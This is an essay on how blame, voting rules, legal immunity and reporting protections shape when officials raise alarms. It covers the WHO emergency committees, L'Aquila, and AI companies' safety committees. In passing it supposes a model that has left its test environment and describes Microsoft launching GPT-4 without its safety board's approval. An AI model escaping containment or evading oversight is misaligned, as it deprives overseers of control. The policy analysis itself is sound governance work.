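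In one experiment, people could take money in exchange for letting a mouse die. Of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose, and all eight of a group's mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% took it, and every mouse died. People who thought someone else in their group would probably take the money were much more willing to take it themselves.

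The difference of about 13 percentage points was only just statistically significant, but a second experiment found a larger one. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. When participants repeated the exercise, the share rose by another 12.5 points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. When group members instead chose one after another, about 95% kept the money if someone before them had done so, compared with about a third if nobody had.

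The mice survived only if all eight members refused the money. An alarm committee that needs unanimity to escalate works the same way, because a member who wants to raise the alarm can expect somebody else to block it. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against requiring unanimity for an alarm than against committees in general. They also suggest voting simultaneously, so that an early vote for doing nothing doesn't discourage later voters.

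Spreading blame can nevertheless make members bolder. The earlier official, who cared as much about a unit of public loss as a unit of blame, expected to lose 5 units from a false alarm and 56 from a missed warning, so he acted once the probability of a real emergency reached about 8%. On a committee of five, he might bear a fifth of the blame but still care about the whole public loss. His losses would then fall to 1.8 and 51.2, and he would act at about 3%. But if he also felt only a fifth of the responsibility for the public loss, both losses would shrink by the same proportion and he would again act at about 8%. Spreading blame makes members bolder only if it reduces their blame more than their sense of responsibility, and the experiments by Falk and colleagues give reason to worry that it may not.

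Even when any one member can raise the alarm, each may wait for another to do it. Suppose every member sees a danger. Speaking up brings 1 unit of blame on whoever does it, while silence from everyone brings 4 units on each member. One person alone would speak, since 1 is less than 4. With n members, each is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when 1 = 4qⁿ⁻¹, where q is the chance that any one member stays silent. With two members, q is 25% and the chance that nobody speaks is 6%. These rise to 71% and 18% with five members.

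A committee member who sees a danger may wait for someone else to act, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. This would undo much of the benefit of a one-vote rule, which was supposed to ensure that the committee missed almost nothing. Requiring every member to record a vote helps, because a member who sees a danger and waits must then go on record as saying there is none.

### Voting strategically under unanimity

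Requiring unanimity may protect against false alarms less than the table suggests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote makes a difference only if all the others have voted to convict, and if they have, the defendant is probably guilty. A juror who privately doubts the case may therefore vote to convict. In the model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

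The same reasoning applies to an alarm. Suppose a shutdown needs all five votes, the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and the members want what is best for society. A member who sees no danger knows that his vote matters only if the other four have all voted for a shutdown. If they voted honestly, the chance of danger is then 86% even given his own doubts, so he should vote for the shutdown too. But if every member who saw no danger did this, the votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, each of these members votes for the shutdown about 28% of the time. Compared with honest voting, this raises the share of dangers the committee catches from 17% to 29%, but it also raises the false alarm rate from 0.03% to 1.3%.

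A one-vote rule causes the opposite problem. A member who sees danger knows that his vote matters only if four colleagues have seen none. In that case the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 0.8%, slightly below the level that justifies even a pause, so he may keep quiet.

People do vote in this way to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports experiments with groups of three or six. When verdicts had to be unanimous, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. Group decisions fit the theory less well.

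Talking before the vote may also restore honest voting, since members can tell each other what they know instead of guessing what others know from a hypothetical tie. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added communication and mistrials to the model and found general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule. However, Feddersen told Chen in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

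The result about mistrials depends on what happens after a deadlock. A court can hold a new trial before another jury, and the defendant's guilt doesn't change in the meantime. But if an alarm committee deadlocks, the model keeps running and the danger may grow. A committee that requires unanimity for a shutdown could get part of the benefit of a retrial by treating a divided vote as an order to pause and gather more evidence.

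### The WHO's Emergency Committee

The WHO has had to make emergency decisions in public. Its Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, advises the Director-General on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alert under the International Health Regulations. The Director-General convenes the committee and makes the final decision.

The committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern. It advised that the outbreak did not yet qualify, though members agreed that the situation was urgent. China announced containment measures in Wuhan the same day, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the members back on 23 January. By then China had confirmed 557 cases, 17 of them fatal, and the committee heard that the virus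 was spreading between people. It remained divided and offered to meet again in about ten days. WHO's (2020) statement on the meetings included no vote count.

Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency "given its restrictive and binary nature", an objection to the response as well as to the evidence. A member who thought the outbreak deserved a moderate alarm had to choose between one that seemed too strong and none at all. The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

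On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared an emergency. China's confirmed cases had risen to 7,711, about 14 times the total a week earlier, and 18 other countries had reported cases. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) repeated the request for an intermediate level of alert, preferably one that countries could create without renegotiating the regulations.

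The committee changed its advice after a week, but cases were multiplying quickly. The effect of the delay is unclear because many governments did little even after the declaration. Tedros could legally have declared an emergency on 23 January without the committee's support. He may have waited partly because he could have been blamed for ignoring his experts if the outbreak had then faded, though he may also have agreed with them.

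Tedros acted differently over mpox, then known as monkeypox. The committee met for the second time on 21 July 2022, with 15 of its 16 members taking part. WHO (2022) reported 14,533 probable and confirmed cases in 72 countries since the start of the year, including five deaths. WHO rated the global risk as moderate, as it had in June. The members reached no consensus, and two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway.

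Tedros told reporters that nine members had opposed the declaration and six had supported it. GDN Online reported that he had to act as a tie-breaker, although the committee was not evenly split. He had usually endorsed the committee's recommendations before, according to Inquirer News' *Monkeypox outbreak is global health emergency*.

How people described the vote affected how much blame Tedros might face. The magazine *Science* first ran a headline saying that he had "rejected" the committee's advice. A clarification to Kupferschmidt's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* records that the magazine changed the headline after the WHO explained that a committee without a consensus had given no advice. WHYY's *UN health agency chief declares monkeypox a global emergency* reports that the WHO's emergencies chief, Michael Ryan, likewise said that Tedros was not going against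 the committee. The custom of seeking consensus left Tedros freer to act, because under majority rule the committee would have advised against the declaration and he would have had to overrule it.

It also made the process less predictable. Clare Wenham, a researcher on global health policy, told Kupferschmidt that the committee's failure to agree when an outbreak clearly met the legal criteria showed how inconsistently the system worked. She argued that governments will respond to an alarm only if they trust that the process is the same each time. A published voting rule would help make it consistent. Six of the 15 experts voted to raise the alarm, the same share as two out of five, so their votes would have met the low threshold suggested above for a reversible step.

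The missing intermediate level matters because a declaration is harder to treat as a small step when other countries may respond with travel and trade restrictions that the WHO does not control. Countries amended the regulations in June 2024, but they added a level at the top, called a "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency caused by an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The amendments, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, let the Director-General distinguish a catastrophe from a lesser emergency, but a committee facing the evidence of 22 January 2020 would still have no alert below an international emergency to recommend.

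### Safety committees inside AI companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has clearer formal powers than most. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. In September 2024 the company made it a board committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with California's attorney general preserved this power. The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's risk thresholds.

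Very little is public about how the committee has used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee's proceedings were confidential, and declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has acted quietly, has never needed to act, or has been unwilling to act.

A board committee with power over releases reviews finished models, so it would probably not have heard in time about the hacking test that OpenAI's on-call staff let continue on 27 June. Below the board, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which recommends what to do about dangerous capabilities under the company's 2025 safety framework. The company's leaders can accept or reject these recommendations, so the group is advisory, and its advice can make a cautious decision easier or harder to defend.

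Under the safety policy Anthropic used in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the company's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board. Blame is easier to assign to two named people than to a committee, but each of them also has more to lose personally from a false alarm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework mentions several internal councils that may review dangerous capabilities, but it does not specify how many members must agree or what happens if they don't.

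A committee's approval means little if people can launch without it. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before release. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in June 2024 that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had. The consequences were minor, but the episode shows why a committee needs some control over the launch itself, such as a technical block that only the committee can lift.

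Without revealing trade secrets, developers could also report each year how often a committee met, who called the meetings, how the votes split and how many releases or training runs it delayed. This would give outsiders some evidence of whether the committee can say no.

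## Legal immunity for officials who act in good faith

Committee members can share the blame for a decision, but a court can still punish each of them. A legislature that wants them to raise alarms earlier can grant them legal immunity, but it has to choose which lawsuits and prosecutions to bar. Barring all of them may achieve very little.

### Protecting one mistake or both

The official in the earlier example expects 4 units of blame for a false alarm and 6 for a missed warning, so he acts once he thinks the probability of an emergency has reached 40%. If an immunity halves only his blame for false alarms, this threshold falls to 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. If it halves both kinds of blame, he has less to fear, but the threshold stays at 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

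Immunity that covers both mistakes does help if the official also cares about the public. Suppose a unit of public loss weighs on him as much as a tenth of a unit of blame. Society loses 1 from a false alarm and 50 from a missed warning, so these losses add 0.1 to how much a false alarm weighs on him and 5 to how much a missed warning does. Without immunity, he acts once the probability of a real emergency reaches about 27%. Halving the blame for both mistakes lowers this threshold to 21%, because his concern for the public then counts for more relative to his fear of blame.

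| Effect of the immunity | Acts at, if he cares only about blame | Acts at, if he also cares a little about the public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 27% |
| Halves blame for false alarms | 25% | 16% |
| Halves both kinds of blame | 40% | 21% |
| Halves blame for missed warnings | 57% | 34% |
| Removes all blame | Undefined | 2% |

A real statute is unlikely to halve both kinds of blame, because it removes only the legal part, which may be large for one mistake and small for the other. A law that bars all lawsuits can therefore make officials bolder or more timid, depending on which lawsuits they had reason to fear. If lawsuits account for 3 of the 4 units of blame for a false alarm and 1 of the 6 for a missed warning, barring them leaves 1 and 5, and the official acts once the probability of a real emergency reaches 17%. If they account for 1 of the 4 and 4 of the 6, barring them leaves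 3 and 2, and he waits until the probability reaches 60%.

An official deciding whether to shut down an AI system probably has more to fear from lawsuits over a false alarm than from lawsuits over failing to act. A company that was shut down knows what it lost and who gave the order, and it can afford lawyers. People hurt after an official failed to act would have to show that an order would have protected them. This is a guess, because governments have hardly used this power.

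Too much immunity can make officials act too readily. With the losses used earlier, a shutdown that does society 25 units of harm is justified only if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 33%. An official who waits until 40% is a little too slow to order one, but an immunity that halves his blame for false alarms would lower his threshold to 25%, which is too low. Cutting that blame from 4 units to 3 would bring his threshold to 33%. The strongest immunity should therefore cover reversible steps, where society's threshold is far below his.

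### How American law words the protection

Qualified immunity protects American officials from personally paying damages when someone accuses them of violating a right. The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), in which a former Air Force employee claimed that White House aides had conspired to get him dismissed. The Court refused to give the aides automatic absolute immunity, but held that officials using their discretion are generally safe from damages unless they violate a "clearly established" right that a reasonable person would have known about.

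This test does not distinguish between acting and failing to act, but it probably protects officials more when they respond to a false alarm than when they miss a real emergency, since a shutdown order interferes with somebody's property or business more obviously than inaction does. It would also give strong protection to the first officials who use a new power over AI, because courts would have had little time to establish anyone's rights against it.

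The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government over wrongs by its employees, with exceptions listed in the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions*. The discretionary-function exception bars claims based on an employee's use of a discretionary power or failure to use it, even if the employee abused that discretion. A separate exception bars claims for damage caused by imposing a quarantine but doesn't mention failing to impose one. The discretionary-function exception would usually cover a decision not to quarantine.

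The discretionary-function exception can bar a claim even when a trial court has found the government negligent. In *Dalehite v. United States*, reproduced by FindLaw, victims of a large fertilizer explosion sued the government. The trial court found several kinds of negligence, including a failure to warn handlers that the fertilizer was dangerous, but the Supreme Court held that the exception barred the claim as a matter of law.

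California's Emergency Services Act also protects both action and inaction. Under section 8655 of the California Government Code, the state and local governments are not liable for performing, or failing to perform, a discretionary function in carrying out the Act. Southwestern Law School's *Summary of Immunities Applicable to Emergency Response* (2022) adds that employees and volunteers have immunity too. It quotes the court in the *LaBadie* case, which reasoned that the state must be able to act "with speed and confidence, unhampered by fear of tort liability". The court used this argument about acting to support an immunity that also covers failing to act.

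Section 955.1 of the California Government Code (2023) covers earthquake warnings. The governor may issue a warning if a prediction has scientific validity. The state and its employees are not liable for injuries from the "issuance or nonissuance" of a warning, or for gathering and evaluating the evidence beforehand. Local officials who receive a warning may act on it or refuse to, with the same protection.

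| Rule | Whom it protects | Covers acting? | Covers failing to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified immunity | Officials facing personal claims for damages | Yes | Not expressly, but the test covers any conduct |
| Discretionary-function exception | The federal government | Yes | Yes |
| Federal quarantine exception | The federal government | Yes, for imposing a quarantine | No |
| California Emergency Services Act | State and local governments, employees and volunteers | Yes | Yes |
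| California earthquake-warning rule | State and local governments and their employees | Yes | Yes |

The best defense of immunity for a decision not to warn is that it removes a reason to avoid evidence. A governor who could be liable for ignoring a prediction would have a reason not to ask seismologists for one, and a regulator could likewise avoid asking for a developer's test results. But protecting a decision not to warn also removes a reason to act, which seems to defeat the purpose. Immunity for collecting evidence, whatever the official then does with it, removes the reason to avoid evidence without excusing every failure to act.

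### The drafting choices

Most immunities protect an official's decision to act but not carelessness in carrying it out. Section 855.4 of the California Government Code, which covers disease control, protects a decision to act or not act even if the official abused their discretion, but it requires due care in carrying out the decision. Under a similar rule, an AI regulator would not be liable for deciding to suspend a model but might have to pay damages if it carelessly suspended the wrong one.

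Immunity may also require that the official actually made a decision. According to *California Government Tort Claims Immunities*, a guide by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, the state's immunity for discretionary decisions does not protect a public body that did not in fact exercise discretion. This condition is useful when immunity covers inaction, because it protects an official who weighs the evidence and decides to wait but not one who never reads the report.

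A binding rule can remove discretion. Kreindler's *Discretionary Function Exception*, another law firm's guide, explains that the federal exception does not apply if a statute or regulation prescribes what the employee must do. If a regulation required an agency to suspend any model that crossed a certain threshold, the government could lose its protection when an employee ignored the rule, but would keep it when he followed the rule with due care, because the exception also covers employees carrying out statutes and regulations, even invalid ones. Section 815.6 of the California Code makes a public body liable if it neglects a mandatory duty meant to prevent a particular kind of injury and that injury results, unless it can show reasonable diligence.

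A legislature could therefore make the immunity favor action by combining it with an automatic trigger, so that officials are protected if they follow the trigger and ignoring it creates liability. This is close to halving only the blame for false alarms, though the liability often falls on the agency and affects the official only if his superiors hold him responsible. The trigger must also be set by statute or regulation, since a company's voluntary threshold creates no mandatory duty for an official.

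Good faith is hard to define. Before 1982, an American official could lose qualified immunity for acting with malicious intent. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Harlow* because disputes about motive had often allowed weak claims to reach trial. One of the aides in the case argued that nearly eight years of evidence-gathering had failed to show that he had injured anyone. Immunity does little to reassure other officials if it takes that long to establish.

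An objective test is quicker but protects some officials who acted from bad motives. A regulator could suspend a model to help a competitor and still keep his immunity if the suspension violated no clearly established right. One remedy is to list specific kinds of dishonesty that forfeit protection. Under section 820.21 of the California Code, child protection workers lose immunity for acts such as maliciously fabricating evidence. Southwestern Law School also cites a case in which the state had no immunity for intentional misrepresentations about the safety of pesticides it used.

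None of the rules in the table expressly excludes gross negligence, or carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Qualified immunity comes closest, since LSU Law Center's *The Clearly Established Rights Test* notes that "plainly incompetent" officials cannot invoke it. Excluding gross negligence gives officials a reason to check the evidence and some victims a remedy. But a company's lawyers can call almost any mistake grossly negligent, and a court may need a trial to decide whether it was. A narrower exclusion, such as one for officials who order a shutdown without reading the test report, would be easier to apply.

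A statute must also assign the burden of proof. An official who seeks absolute immunity in a federal court must show that public policy requires it. An honest official with no notes might be unable to prove his good faith, but a company might also be unable to prove a dishonest official's bad faith, because the official would control most of the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to presume good faith if the official wrote down his reasons at the time.

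Some immunities begin only when an official declares an emergency. The US health secretary can issue a declaration under the PREP Act, a 2005 law that, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Declarations and Federal Frameworks*, provides immunity for specified work on medical countermeasures, such as vaccines. Southwestern Law School advises California's public bodies to declare an emergency so that the Emergency Services Act's immunity will apply. Tying immunity to a declaration gives officials a reason both to declare an emergency and to prolong it. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving Legislative Oversight of Emergency Authorities* (2025) found that California's terminated emergencies since late 2003 had remained in effect for about three and a half years on average.

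An immunity is also less useful when its limits are unclear. Cass (1987) complained that the wording of the federal discretionary-function exception did little to clarify its scope. If an official cannot know whether the law protects him until a judge rules years later, he has to decide as if it might not.

### The L'Aquila prosecution

The American rules above concern financial liability, but officials can also fear prison. The best-known case began with a series of small earthquakes around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in October 2008. More than 100 tremors shook the area in March 2009, and an amateur seismologist, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed residents by claiming that radon gas could reveal an imminent earthquake. On the morning of 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, but a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

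*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) uses more than 1,100 pages of trial documents to reconstruct what followed. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, telephoned Daniela Stati, a regional councillor, and told her off for the announcement. He said he was sending the Major Risks Committee, a panel of government experts, to L'Aquila for a meeting, which he called a "media move" meant to reassure people.

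The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, warned that a large earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defense was better planning and stronger buildings. Stati thanked the experts for statements that would let her reassure the public. Nobody asked the regional officials what emergency plans they had.

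Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, made the most reassuring statement in a television interview before the meeting that day. He said there was no danger and that the tremors were favorable because they released energy, and he suggested that people have a glass of wine instead of worrying. According to Eos, most experts consider his claim about energy false. Local and national media broadcast the interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting.

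At 3:32 on the morning of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists who had attended the meeting with assessing the risk badly and falsely reassuring residents. Eos stresses that prosecutors did not accuse the seven of failing to predict the earthquake. The charge covered 29 of the deaths. Prosecutors argued that these people would normally have left their homes after a small shock that night but stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

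On 22 October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that this was two years more than the prosecutor had requested, and that Billi thought their guilt greater because they had uncritically taken part in Bertolaso's media operation. He also banned them permanently from public office and ordered each to pay €450,000 in compensation, according to a journal's *Opening Editorial*.

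An appeals court cleared the six scientists on 10 November 2014. Its judges called the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, 2015). They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the deaths but reduced his sentence to two years and suspended it. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015 (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). By then the scientists had faced more than five years of legal proceedings.

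Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, called the trial one of the most misunderstood events in its field. The only lasting conviction was for false reassurance, so the trial is a poor example of officials being punished for a missed warning. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the appeal's outcome seemed appropriate because the scientists' analysis had been technically correct, but added that scientists must take responsibility for how others communicate their findings.

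Immunity should treat reassurance differently from silence. An official who honestly says he doesn't know whether a model is dangerous needs protection if it later causes harm. But telling the public that a model is safe, without evidence, is worse than failing to warn them. *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) argues that officials in countries such as Italy had sometimes played down risks and faced few consequences if they were wrong. Immunity for false reassurance would keep those consequences small.

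### What changed after the convictions

Three months after the L'Aquila convictions, tremors shook the Garfagnana area of Tuscany. On the night of 31 January 2013, local officials advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes. No large earthquake followed. In BBC News' *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, the new head of Civil Protection, Franco Gabrielli, called the alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that if scientists thought the risk was between zero and 40%, they would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero.

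The threshold formula predicts this. If the convictions doubled an official's expected blame for a missed warning from 6 units to 12, he would act at a 25% risk instead of 40%, just as if an immunity had halved his blame for false alarms. Prosecution can also produce earlier alarms, but it distorts the advice officials receive. An official who acts at 25% and is told the risk is 40% will evacuate a town even if the real risk is close to zero.

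The evidence for a lasting change is weak. Gabrielli and Maffini were describing one night, and their department had an interest in criticizing the verdict. Stefano Gresta, the president of the national geophysics institute, acknowledged that the convictions had a large effect, but he also blamed poor communication between the levels of government. The BBC traced that night's escalation to one tweet from a council.

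Long before the trial, on 23 January 1985, a televised warning had also sent Garfagnana residents out of their homes. No earthquake came, and Civil Protection was accused of causing a false alarm (Blitz Quotidiano, 2013). Officials there therefore had reason to fear both raising a false alarm and failing to warn.

Gresta also said that scientists had become more aware that they must limit their role to their results and interpretations. That may make their advice more accurate, but it can also leave a mayor with a probability and nobody willing to help him decide what to do about it. The formula omits the option of declining to advise at all, which scientists can use to avoid both kinds of blame.

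### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used the American military health system to measure how legal immunity changes doctors' decisions. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue over negligent care, but family members treated at the same hospitals can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Closures of military hospitals moved patients to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health, which helped separate the effect of immunity from other differences between patients. They found suggestive evidence that immunity modestly reduced spending on hospital care, with no measurable harm to patients.

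The result supports the idea that fear of lawsuits changes what careful professionals do, but it is awkward for anyone who wants more alarms, because immunity led doctors to do less. An unnecessary scan ordered to guard against a lawsuit over a missed illness resembles a false alarm. Immunity could likewise lead an AI official to raise fewer alarms if most of the lawsuits he fears are about missed warnings.

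The comparison has other limits. Hospitals treat many patients, so researchers can see whether less treatment leads to more deaths. Nobody can check an AI regulator's judgment that way if he orders only two shutdowns in his career. Military doctors still answer to their superiors, and they work within professional standards that AI safety has barely begun to develop. Researchers also can't infer much about a rare catastrophe from finding no measurable harm in routine care.

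### What immunity costs and what it leaves out

Immunity can make officials careless. Someone who cannot be sued for a needless shutdown has less reason to ask for a second test or call the company before signing the order. The military study is mild evidence against this worry. But the doctors in it had daily practice and colleagues who could see their mistakes, and an official who suspects that a model is dangerous may have neither.

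Immunity can also leave victims with nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Anderson v. Creighton* that a lawsuit for damages may be the only realistic remedy when officials abuse their power, but also that such lawsuits do substantial harm to society. Suing the government instead does not always help. Advocate's *Immunities for California public entities and their employees* explains that a public body in California is not liable for an injury if its employee is immune. Southwestern Law School summarizes a case in which a public district cut a levee to divert floodwater, flooded someone else's property and was immune.

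An official with legal immunity can still lose his job or his reputation. Suppose lawsuits account for only a quarter of his blame for either mistake. Even if he gives public losses a weight of 0.1, barring lawsuits lowers his threshold for acting only from 27% to 25%. Sweeping immunity could therefore barely change how early officials act.

Officials can face political attacks for years after an emergency. *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition* (2026) is an opinion piece about a congressional hearing on Anthony Fauci, a leading US government adviser during COVID-19. It warns that experts will stop joining advisory committees if politicians can later treat their changing advice as evidence of crime. It predicts that this damage will appear in the next crisis, so it offers no measurement yet. Immunity from civil damages would not stop a hearing or a criminal investigation.

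### Paying for false alarms

Compensation from public funds partly answers the objection about victims. The government pays the people hurt by a false alarm, and the official who raised it in good faith pays nothing. Victims then have less reason to pursue him, and the public bears the cost of a precaution taken for its benefit.

California already does something like this with property. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the governor can commandeer private property in an emergency, and the state then owes the owner its reasonable value. Southwestern Law School describes a flood case in which a county had immunity for its decisions about a flood plain and a levee, but the owners could still pursue separate claims for compensation for property damage. A court could thus consider the owners' losses without deciding whether the county had been careless.

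Compensating companies for AI false alarms would be expensive if officials acted as early as society should want. Suppose a needless pause costs a company $10 million and a missed danger costs the public $1 billion, the same ratio as 0.5 units to 50. If an official orders pauses when the chance of danger is right at society's threshold of 1%, about 99 will be needless for each one that meets a real danger. Full compensation would cost $990 million for each disaster averted, slightly less than the $1 billion saved, but voters would see 99 payments to AI companies and perhaps no disaster.

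If an agency had to pay compensation from its own budget, its head might punish the official who made the decision more harshly than a court would have, which would restore the blame that immunity had removed. Paying from a central fund would give the head less reason to punish the official. Frontier developers could contribute to the fund in proportion to their revenue, since they create the risk and any of them might need the money.

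The fund should cover direct costs, such as wages for idle staff and refunds to customers, but not all lost profits. A company that recovered all its lost profits would have little reason to help investigators end the pause quickly. A company that hid test results or ignored a binding trigger should get nothing, even if there turned out to be no danger. Customers who lose access to a suspended model may need a separate right to compensation.

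A public fund could also help the victims of missed warnings. In L'Aquila, Billi ordered the defendants and the state to compensate most of those claiming for deaths and injuries. When the appeals court reduced De Bernardinis's sentence, it also removed his duty to pay for loss of life or injury. Relatives of the dead shouted "Shame!" in the courtroom. A fund that paid regardless of guilt would have given the relatives some money without requiring seven convictions, but not the admission of responsibility that many probably wanted.

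Payment would have to come quickly to help much. California sets no deadline for paying the owners of commandeered property. A large developer could survive a long wait, but a small company that depends on a suspended model might run out of money before it was paid.

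## Legal protection for people who report and companies that pause

Officials rarely see the first signs of danger. More often, a researcher notices that a model has left its test environment, or an outside evaluator gets an alarming result. If they report it, the researcher could lose his job and the evaluator could lose the next contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Immunity for officials doesn't remove these risks, so officials may still not receive the warnings they need to act early.

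### What a reporting safe harbor offers

A reporting safe harbor protects people from certain penalties if they tell the right body about a problem. The rules must specify what people must report, to whom and by when, which penalties they avoid, and what conduct forfeits the protection. These terms are very different for pilots, banks, and employees of AI companies in California.

| | NASA's aviation reports | US banks' reports | California's AI law (SB 53) |
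|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unsafe events, including the reporter's own mistakes | Transactions that may involve a crime | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the AI law |
| Recipient | NASA, which does not regulate pilots | The Treasury's financial crimes office | The attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |
| Deadline | 10 days | Usually 30 days | None for employees |
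| Protection | No fine or suspension for the breach | No liability to the customer | No retaliation by the employer |
| Main exclusions | Deliberate breaches, crimes and accidents | Possibly reports made in bad faith | Reports without reasonable cause |
| Penalty for silence | None | Fines and prosecution | None for employees |

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

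The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts remove the names and send each reporter a dated receipt, which a pilot can show if the FAA later learns of the reported breach some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if the breach was unintentional, they reported it within ten days, and they have had no violation in the previous five years.

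The waiver gives pilots less reason to stay quiet because it lowers the penalty for speaking up, but it doesn't lower the blame for a crash. Pilots and other aviation workers now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people will report their own mistakes on these terms. It doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevent, and NASA can't use them to calculate how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Some pilots also report trivial slips just to get the receipt.

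AI companies could use a similar system for near misses. Suppose an engineer discovers that he left a hacking test connected to the internet overnight, and nothing happened. He has the best evidence of the weakness, but he also has the most reason to hide it. A neutral body could collect such reports from every developer, remove the names and give the other developers the kind of warning that TWA never received.

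### Banks that report their customers

American banks must report transactions that they suspect involve crime. Since 1992 federal law has protected them from lawsuits by the customers they report, though appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must have acted in good faith. Banks can also be punished for failing to report. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion, partly for failing to monitor and report suspicious transactions.

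A bank therefore risks little by reporting an innocent customer and a great deal by missing a criminal. The economist Előd Takáts analysed the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). His model works roughly as follows:

1. A bank spends money examining transactions, but it can never be certain which ones are criminal.
2. It either reports a transaction or does not, and a report reveals little about how strong the suspicion is.
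3. The government uses the reports to choose which transactions to investigate, and it can't investigate them all.
4. If a transaction that the bank did not report turns out to be criminal, the government fines the bank. It can't verify how suspicious the transaction looked at the time, so it can't excuse honest mistakes.
5. A moderate fine makes the bank more careful. A very large one makes it report transactions it barely suspects, and in the extreme case it reports everything. It then has no reason to examine anything.

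An invented example shows how this makes useful warnings harder to find. A bank handles 10,000 transactions. It estimates that 100 of them each have a 50% chance of involving crime, 900 each have a 5% chance and 9,000 each have a 0.1% chance. A report costs the bank 1 unit, so it reports a transaction whenever the chance of crime times the fine exceeds 1. Investigators have time for 100 reports and must pick them at random.

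| Fine for a missed crime | Bank reports if the chance of crime exceeds | Reports | Share that are real | Crimes investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 9.5% | About 10 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 1% | About 1 |

With the largest fine, the bank reports every crime, but investigators catch almost none of them. The bank has no reason to report less, because it doesn't have to carry out the wasted investigations. Takáts suggests reducing the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 9 units would return a bank facing a fine of 100 to a reporting threshold of 10%.

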